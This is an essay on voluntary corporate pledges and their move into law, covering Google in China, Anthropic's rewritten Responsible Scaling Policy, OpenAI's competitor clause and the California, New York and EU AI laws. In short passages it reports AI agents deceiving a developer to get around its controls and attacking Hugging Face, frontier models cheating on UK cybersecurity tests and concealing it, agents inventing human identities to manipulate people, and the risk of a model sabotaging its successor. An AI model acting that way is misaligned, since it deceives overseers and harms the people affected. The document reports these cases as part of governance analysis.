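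Google already belonged to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) when it left China. GNI members may follow local law, so Google did more than it had promised by leaving. But it had just suffered a serious attack, was well behind its Chinese competitor Baidu, and earned only a small share of its revenue in China. It probably gave up much less by leaving than a company that depended on China would have.

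The number of internet users in China had about doubled by 2017, and that year Google secretly began work on Dragonfly, a censored search app. The Intercept exposed the project on 1 August 2018 using leaked documents, which showed that the app would block searches about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. The Intercept later reported that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers. The police could then have asked Google who had searched for a banned topic, which would have made Dragonfly considerably worse than google.cn.

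About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter, and several people resigned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a House committee in December that the company had no current plans to launch search in China. In July 2019 another executive told a Senate subcommittee that Google had ended the project.

Google was a GNI member the whole time, and GNI's board found in its 2018–19 assessment round that the company was making good-faith efforts. Dragonfly wasn't clearly a breach, since Google never launched it. But GNI expects members to assess the human rights risks of such a product early, and The Intercept reported that managers had shut Google's privacy and security staff out of important meetings. As far as the public can tell, Dragonfly was stopped by the leak and the employees rather than by GNI's procedures.

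### Apple stays

Apple had far more to lose, because Greater China accounted for about a fifth of its sales in 2018 and its suppliers assembled most iPhones there. A Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required companies to keep certain data inside the country. In February 2018, Apple transferred operation of its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by a provincial government, and began storing the accounts' encryption keys in China.

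While Apple kept the encryption keys in the United States, Chinese police who wanted the photos in a dissident's account had to go through the American legal system. After Apple moved the keys to China, the police could use a Chinese order. Apple said it controlled the keys and had built no back door, but it also had to obey Chinese law.

Two years earlier, Apple had fought the FBI over a locked iPhone. Apple said that it had argued against the Chinese rules and lost, and that its only alternative was to stop offering iCloud in China, which would have been worse for its customers. That may be true, but a company can use the same reasoning to justify almost any concession, because it can nearly always say that whoever replaced it would behave worse. Anthropic made a similar case for dropping its promise.

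### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). If a new model needed safeguards that Anthropic hadn't finished building, the company would have to stop until it had built them.

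Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception to its commitments, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how that exception grew. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

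On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth about military uses of Claude, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its existing ASL-3 safeguards, publishing a risk report every three to six months, and working towards a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Protection against theft by the best-resourced governments, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own future obligation, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

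An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay, and it depends on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
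- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The most likely situation falls between these cases. Suppose three companies, including Anthropic, expect to build such a model within the same few months, and one of the others has poor security. Anthropic has no duty to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly in the lead and even one careless competitor is enough to remove that duty.

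In that situation Anthropic might justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the danger others have already created. It would then have to publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report. These requirements are a real check on the chief executive, but they govern only how Anthropic decides, and the board and trust are free to agree with him.

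### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, and it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

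In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few people.

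The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Williams and Freund also point out that, under the old policy, a company that had to pause when its model crossed a threshold had a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining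 how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. The new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to publish a case.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the line to avoid crossing it. That same day, the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It had made that promise to avoid relying solely on such subjective judgements, and a company simply trying to escape scrutiny probably wouldn't have made it.

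The collective-action argument is strongest when the harm would happen anyway. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, Anthropic prevents little by withholding its own. The argument is weaker for dangers that start inside Anthropic. If the company's most advanced model might sabotage the training of its successor, a pause removes that danger whatever OpenAI or Google does. The old promise covered both kinds of danger, and Anthropic could have kept it for the second.

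### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz thinks it did, although he thanks the company for admitting the change openly and in advance. His best evidence is what employees told people about the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were very clear and objected to "exceedingly lazy takes".

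Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy and followed its own procedure for doing so, so in that narrow sense it didn't break the policy. But employees had told people outside the company to treat the policy as binding, and some of those people were less critical of Anthropic as a result. It seems fair to call this a broken promise, even if Anthropic was right to break it.

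Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy.

The exception in the old policy is a weaker defence than it appears. It applied when another developer had already reached the danger, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach it first. Williams and Freund describe the same change as a move from strict default safeguards, which Anthropic might loosen if others were lax, to looser defaults, which it may tighten if others are careful.

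Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. In their account, Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected a real pause. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new risk reports. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. It is hard to reject either suggestion on collective-action grounds, because neither would put the company far behind.

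Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, from April, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't require a pause. That may be sincere, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken a commitment only to consider pausing. Later in April the company gave the trust more power over outside reviews, and in May it redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

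The July revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools double the speed of research but a shortage of chips keeps overall progress at its old pace. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, and none of the revisions had restored the promise to pause.

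### What other companies allow themselves

OpenAI also added a competitor clause to its safety framework in April 2025. The clause lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

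For example, if a competitor released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with a filter that anyone could get around, OpenAI could loosen its own filter, arguing that would-be terrorists already had the other model. This clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because it requires an actual release and a public admission. But OpenAI decides whether it has met each condition. And if several companies adopt such clauses, the most careless developer will have a lot of influence over how careful the others remain.

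A clause like this at least gives the public advance warning. Companies can also leave a pledge altogether. In July 2026, Meta left RE100, a campaign whose corporate members promise to use only renewable electricity. That promise was not about AI safety, but AI data centres use a great deal of power and have probably made it more expensive to keep. Meta's open departure made it clear that the company no longer accepted the campaign's terms, whereas a member that stayed and quietly missed its target might go unnoticed for some time.

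### The cost of keeping, breaking or rewriting a pledge

A simple model helps explain when a company will keep a pledge, break it secretly or rewrite it openly. Suppose keeping the pledge costs the company C. Breaking it secretly costs S if someone finds out, which has probability p, so the expected cost is p × S. Rewriting it openly costs R, mostly in lost trust. The company picks the cheapest option. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and only illustrate the reasoning.

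| Situation | Keep (C) | Break secretly (p × S) | Rewrite openly (R) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 70 | Keep |
| Competitors catch up | 400 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 70 | Break secretly |
| Watchdogs also improve | 400 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 70 | Rewrite openly |
| Critics also punish rewriting twice as hard | 400 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 140 | Break secretly |

In the first row, the company keeps its word, and an observer might conclude that it is trustworthy. The company has the same character in the second row, and the only difference is that keeping its word would now mean losing customers to competitors while it waited.

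In the third row, better watchdogs make the company more honest, but they don't make it keep the pledge. It will keep the pledge only if breaking it secretly and rewriting it openly both cost more than 400. Better watchdogs alone can't achieve this, because even certain exposure would cost only 200, so the penalty would have to be larger as well. The other solution is to reduce C, the cost of keeping the pledge. If a law made every competitor take the same precautions, C might fall back to something like 50, which is essentially Anthropic's argument for regulation.

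The last row is awkward for Anthropic's critics, because punishing a company for openly withdrawing a promise may teach the next one to withdraw quietly. Some criticism is still needed, because a company that faces no consequences for rewriting its promises will rewrite them whenever it likes. But harsh criticism of open changes works best when secret breaches are likely to be discovered and punished more severely.

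The cases fit the model loosely. Google may have underestimated the chance that someone would leak Dragonfly, which a few hundred of its employees reportedly knew about. Anthropic would have had trouble breaking its promise in secret because so many of its staff cared about it, so its decision to rewrite the promise is unsurprising. But nobody knows the real figures, and anyone can choose figures afterwards that explain whatever a company did.

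The model also leaves out the founders' convictions and the loyalty of staff. Founders who believe their product could kill people may accept a loss that an ordinary manager would refuse, if they have enough control to do so. Anthropic's founders seem to have that control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October share-sale filing that a special class of shares lets them largely run it indefinitely. Loyal employees at Google protested against Dragonfly, but loyalty might also lead staff to keep a secret to protect their company.

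### Anthropic reaches a threshold and slows down

Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 is harder to explain with costs alone. On 10 November the company told the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the filing based this claim "on what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. The day before, Anthropic had published a system card saying that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom that the threshold had been met.

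After a similar finding, the old policy would have called for stricter safeguards, and a pause if they weren't ready. The new one calls mainly for the company's own plans, which include recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for signs of trouble. The appendix is unlikely to require a delay, because Amodei says leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

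Anthropic slowed down despite the risk to its competitive position. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

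This counts against the view that Anthropic will never give up any of its lead. In October Mowshowitz had read the share-sale filing as meaning that the company wouldn't slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators, but a month later it slowed down alone. After the February rewrite he had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Six weeks is probably too short to settle that. The shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

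Along with the delay, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Outsiders couldn't check by themselves whether Anthropic keeps this promise, but METR's team inside the company might be able to. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times describes the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

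In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself. Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods would then add up to 12 weeks, compared with about 12 to 18 months under Amodei's own recommendation. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first step, and says they may increase, but they are still a good measure of how long the company thinks it can wait if its competitors don't.

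In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these steps as a demonstration of rules he wants Congress to impose on every developer. Such a law would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so the delay may partly serve the company's interests. But a company that believed the danger was real would also want everyone to slow down, so this doesn't make the delay insincere.

No pledge required Google to leave China in 2010 or Anthropic to postpone its training in 2026, and each company chose when to act. Anthropic's 2023 promise would have fixed the conditions for stopping in advance, and those conditions might have arisen when the company was short of money or behind OpenAI. Developers will probably announce more delays like Anthropic's in November, lasting weeks and timed to do them little harm, and few will again promise to stop whenever a test produces a specified result.

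## When voluntary pledges become law

A law can make every competitor take the same precautions, which no company can do by making a promise. On one account, pledges make such a law more likely because companies try out procedures and learn which ones work, and legislators then copy the results. On a rival account, pledges make a law less likely because a company that has signed one can tell legislators that the problem is already under control.

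Both accounts can be true of the same pledge. A legislator who wants developers to test for biological weapons risks can copy the tests that some already run, which saves years of work. But a lobbyist can point to those tests as a reason to drop the bill, or to require nothing beyond them.

### A failed bill and two European laws

The Global Online Freedom Act, which Christopher Smith announced at the 2006 hearing about Yahoo, fits the second account. Smith introduced it in several later Congresses, but it never became law. Companies had founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) partly because of the threat of this bill, and one later version would have excused members of GNI or a similar body from some duties. Still, most bills in Congress fail, so GNI may have had little to do with this one's failure.

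Europe fits the first account better. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their services could harm people's fundamental rights, to reduce those risks and to pay for an independent audit. These steps resemble the human rights due diligence in the UN Guiding Principles. The act also requires transparency reports, which companies had published voluntarily for years. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

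GNI's members reused work they had done voluntarily. According to Anjum, the Wikimedia Foundation based its first risk assessment under the act on its 2020 human rights assessment and 2024 children's rights assessment. Like Google's experience, this suggests that a pledge can make a law easier to comply with. It is weaker evidence that the pledge shaped the law, because Wikimedia could have reused its old assessments even if GNI had no influence on the act.

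The act also leaves out most of GNI's central promise, since legislators are unlikely to order companies to resist the state's own police. Legislators have less reason to object to the self-restraint that AI developers promise.

Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023 without penalty. The Digital Services Act is legally binding, so X couldn't opt out while it had European users. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act, partly over its paid blue checkmarks.

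But lawmakers can narrow a duty after it becomes law. The EU's due-diligence directive of 2024 required companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to follow much of the Guiding Principles' voluntary process. In December 2025, before any company had to comply, EU negotiators agreed to raise those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion and to drop an EU-wide rule on when victims could sue. Even the original directive covered little of what customers do with a product, so it would have been of limited use against the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud for surveillance.

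### Three AI laws

California's legislators openly built on the AI pledges in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. They found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public, so they made the practice compulsory. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time it is released.

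New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register and pay a share of the cost of oversight, according to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker. A new state office can write further rules.

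The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses such a risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act, but must show its compliance in some other way.

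| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former pledges that are now duties | Publishing and following a safety framework; reporting on each new model | The same | Testing models for severe risks, reducing those risks and protecting models from theft |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
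| Who enforces it? | The state attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Can a company write and amend its own framework? | Yes, if it publishes any important change, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, under the code, but it must send the framework and updates to the AI Office |

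For the smallest company that counts as large in California, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A fine of that size would hardly affect a choice like the one in the cost model, where keeping a pledge cost $400 million. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, and a company could commit several violations at once, but only the European fine increases with the company's size.

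The European code also comes closest to the promise companies made in Seoul to withhold a model whose risks they cannot control. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. They still write their own criteria, but the Commission can question their judgement and, under the act, order a model off the European market.

### What SB 53 would have changed

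Suppose a developer's framework promises four weeks of tests for biological weapons risks, and managers stop the tests after one. Under the Seoul commitments, nobody outside the company had the job of deciding whether this was a breach. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue the company. If the company also tells the public that it followed its framework, it commits a second violation, unless it had reasonable grounds to believe that was true.

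The managers could avoid this by first changing the framework to promise one week. Since the company has 30 days to publish the change, it could apparently release the model before anyone outside knew about it. However, the report it publishes with the model must summarise how it followed the framework, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. That would have been lawful on these terms, because the company published the new policy with its reasons. But Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, separate from the compliance framework for SB 53 that it published in December 2025. Other developers have good reason to do the same and put only the promises they are sure of keeping in the document that a court can enforce.

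Google would have had more trouble with its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model was large enough for SB 53 to apply, the report would have been due on the day of release. The law exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Google called the release "experimental", but it would be hard to argue that it gave the model to hundreds of millions of free users mainly for evaluation.

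The law would have done less about OpenAI's agents. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. California also keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so the public may not learn which company had an incident.

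Employees gain the most. A developer may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, even if nobody has broken a law. Because breaking the framework is now illegal, other employees who report a violation can rely on California's ordinary whistleblower protection. If a framework promised more than a week of testing and the company rushed its tests into a week, an employee who reported it would have much stronger legal protection than the OpenAI whistleblower had in 2024.

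### What legislators removed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to get outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In the extracts reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objects that the bill regulated models by their size instead of how people would use them, and that it might create a false sense of security. He does not argue there that the companies' pledges made a law unnecessary, as the second account would predict.

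SB 53 was much narrower from the start, and legislators weakened it further to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee noted that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risks. A company that uses no outside testers can therefore comply by saying so, as it could under the Seoul commitments.

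Much the same happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, Davis Polk reports.

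The provisions that survived in both states are close to what the leading developers were already doing. So the pledges may have helped legislators pass a law while also limiting what they asked for. The pledges' influence is easy to overstate, though, because companies would have lobbied against audits and large fines even without signing a pledge. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still listed as opponents of SB 53 after the cuts, while Anthropic supported it.

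Existing practice may set a limit, but not a permanent one. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, that includes independent audits. Newsom has since signed a bill to create a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Adding audits to an existing law is probably easier than including them from the start.

### Congress and the state laws

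In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bring most of these duties into federal law. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the June draft, finds that it would require more outside checking than the state laws do. Every six months, a federally licensed auditor would see a developer's unredacted documents and judge whether its precautions were adequate. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies choose which auditors to hire.

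The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would put rules in California, New York and Illinois at risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considers the draft the best federal framework so far, but thinks this clause makes it worse than nothing as written (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

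Companies have a fair complaint about state laws in principle, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build it to fifty sets of rules. But New York largely copied California, so the rules conflict much less than they might have. Congress has also been reluctant to override state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump tried an executive order instead that December, but federal agencies had missed several of its deadlines by the following April, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

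This dispute matters for the second account because a weak federal law could forestall regulation far more effectively than a pledge. Google and Meta had already signed the Seoul commitments when California passed SB 53, so their pledges didn't prevent state regulation, but a federal law that overrides state laws would.

### Anthropic's draft bill

That is the main fear about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.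 Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a new model gives novices substantial help with making a virus. Under the draft, the evaluator must warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the risk is imminent. The department must then build its own case, and the court owes no deference to either. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge is not told to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

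Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. GNI limits this problem by accrediting its assessors. The FRONTIER Act would limit it with licences, but Anthropic's draft has no equivalent.

The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards. Only Congress could then make the rules stricter. This is an odd choice for Anthropic, which expects AI to change quickly, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's public position. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic had told Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one.

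Anthropic might reasonably want the court hearing as protection from an official who dislikes it, since the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk without first letting it respond. Hashim accepts that this is probably where the draft came from, and also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. But fear of an unfair official doesn't explain why the draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence.

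Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In November Amodei outlined a more demanding law that would require risk assessments, audits, and evaluators placed inside companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow AI development overall. If Anthropic's next draft includes enforceable versions of these measures, critics will have less reason to treat the October text as the company's real position.

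### Why companies ask for regulation

Anthropic and other developers are asking for rules, but they want different ones. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include GNI's director, compares the public proposals of five developers. Anthropic's proposals include a new agency that could block a dangerous model. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but doesn't say whether the centre could stop a release. Google proposes a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, with developers certifying their own models. Microsoft called for licences in 2023. Meta rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month.

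The simplest explanation for these requests is that the people making them are worried. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A rival group favouring lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million.

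Rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. A large developer already has the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up may not (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful models that anyone can download, and they would benefit if the government restricted those competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

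Some executives may mainly want predictable treatment. *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump's promise to leave AI alone began asking for formal rules after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Anthropic's draft fits this motive better than it fits a wish to keep out start-ups, because it mostly restricts what the government can do.

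Companies can request the same regulation for sincere or selfish reasons, so it helps to look at who it would burden. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and it's hard to see how this keeps a small competitor out. A request for an expensive licence for every developer would be more suspicious. A speed limit is harder to judge because it would slow the leading company the most but might also preserve its lead. Legislators don't need to know a company's motive to accept its request for regulation and refuse its wording, for instance by insisting on licensed auditors.

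### The call for mandatory testing

Some governments want to go further than any of the American laws. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They want compulsory testing before release, and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and check compliance.

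The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, so the governments with the most direct power over the leading developers are missing. The signatories could still refuse to let an untested model into their markets, and the EU already has a law and an enforcement office to build on.

A week later the United States announced its voluntary accord, and in November France hosted the Paris Call. According to the second account, these governments chose pledges instead of compulsory tests. But they may have been unwilling to legislate anyway. A government can also support a voluntary pledge while asking for a law, as Canada did when it signed both the September call and the Paris Call.

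The laws passed so far suggest that legislators will next require what developers have already done, such as outside audits and incident reports. A duty to withhold a dangerous model will probably take longer in the United States, where legislators in California and New York each passed a bill with such a duty but later accepted a law without it. If Congress lets an agency block a model because a licensed auditor found its safeguards inadequate, that will count against this forecast.

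## Where the comparison between digital rights and AI safety fails

Legislators can turn a promise of self-restraint into law more easily than a promise to resist the police, so AI pledges may not follow the course of those made under the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The two fields also differ in who suffers from a broken promise, who can detect it, how many companies matter and whether anyone can repair the harm. Some of these differences make AI pledges stronger than the digital-rights record suggests, and others weaker. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have also promised to regulate themselves, and their hazards are in some ways closer to those of AI.

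### Governments that want the same safeguards

A phone company's promise to protect its users makes it harder for police to get a protester's messages. But few governments want a novice to get help making a virus, so when an AI developer promises to block such requests, officials have a reason to help it keep the promise and to complain if it doesn't.

Governments can also contribute expertise and testing to AI safety. OpenAI points out that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence that no private company can replicate. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models Britain's AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. GNI can't expect this kind of help, because police forces won't check whether companies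 such as Google resist police orders firmly enough.

This should make AI pledges stronger, but governments can be unreliable allies. The United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, according to *AI Governance* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). Officials can also keep their standards secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, which makes it hard for a watchdog to tell whether a model has met it. Government tests can also cause incidents. During one of the British institute's security evaluations, AI agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

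Governments are also less keen on safeguards that restrict their own use of AI. The Defense Department, for example, punished Anthropic for keeping two such limits. State support therefore strengthens promises to prevent harm from criminals or malfunctioning models, but GNI's experience is still the better guide to promises about surveillance and weapons.

### Accidents that hurt the developer

The Shi Tao case embarrassed Yahoo, but the company's servers and products worked as well as before. A careless AI developer can damage its own business much more directly, because its agent may delete files or break into systems on the developer's own network, and customers may stop trusting the product. Self-interest can therefore supply some of the pressure that had to come from campaigners in digital rights.

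A developer's incentive to prevent accidents depends on how much of the damage it would bear. Trout (2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*) argues that AI companies share a reputation, so one company's accident would hurt them all. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the subject, but the nuclear industry's history supports the point. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators in the United States and Japan turned against the whole industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong.

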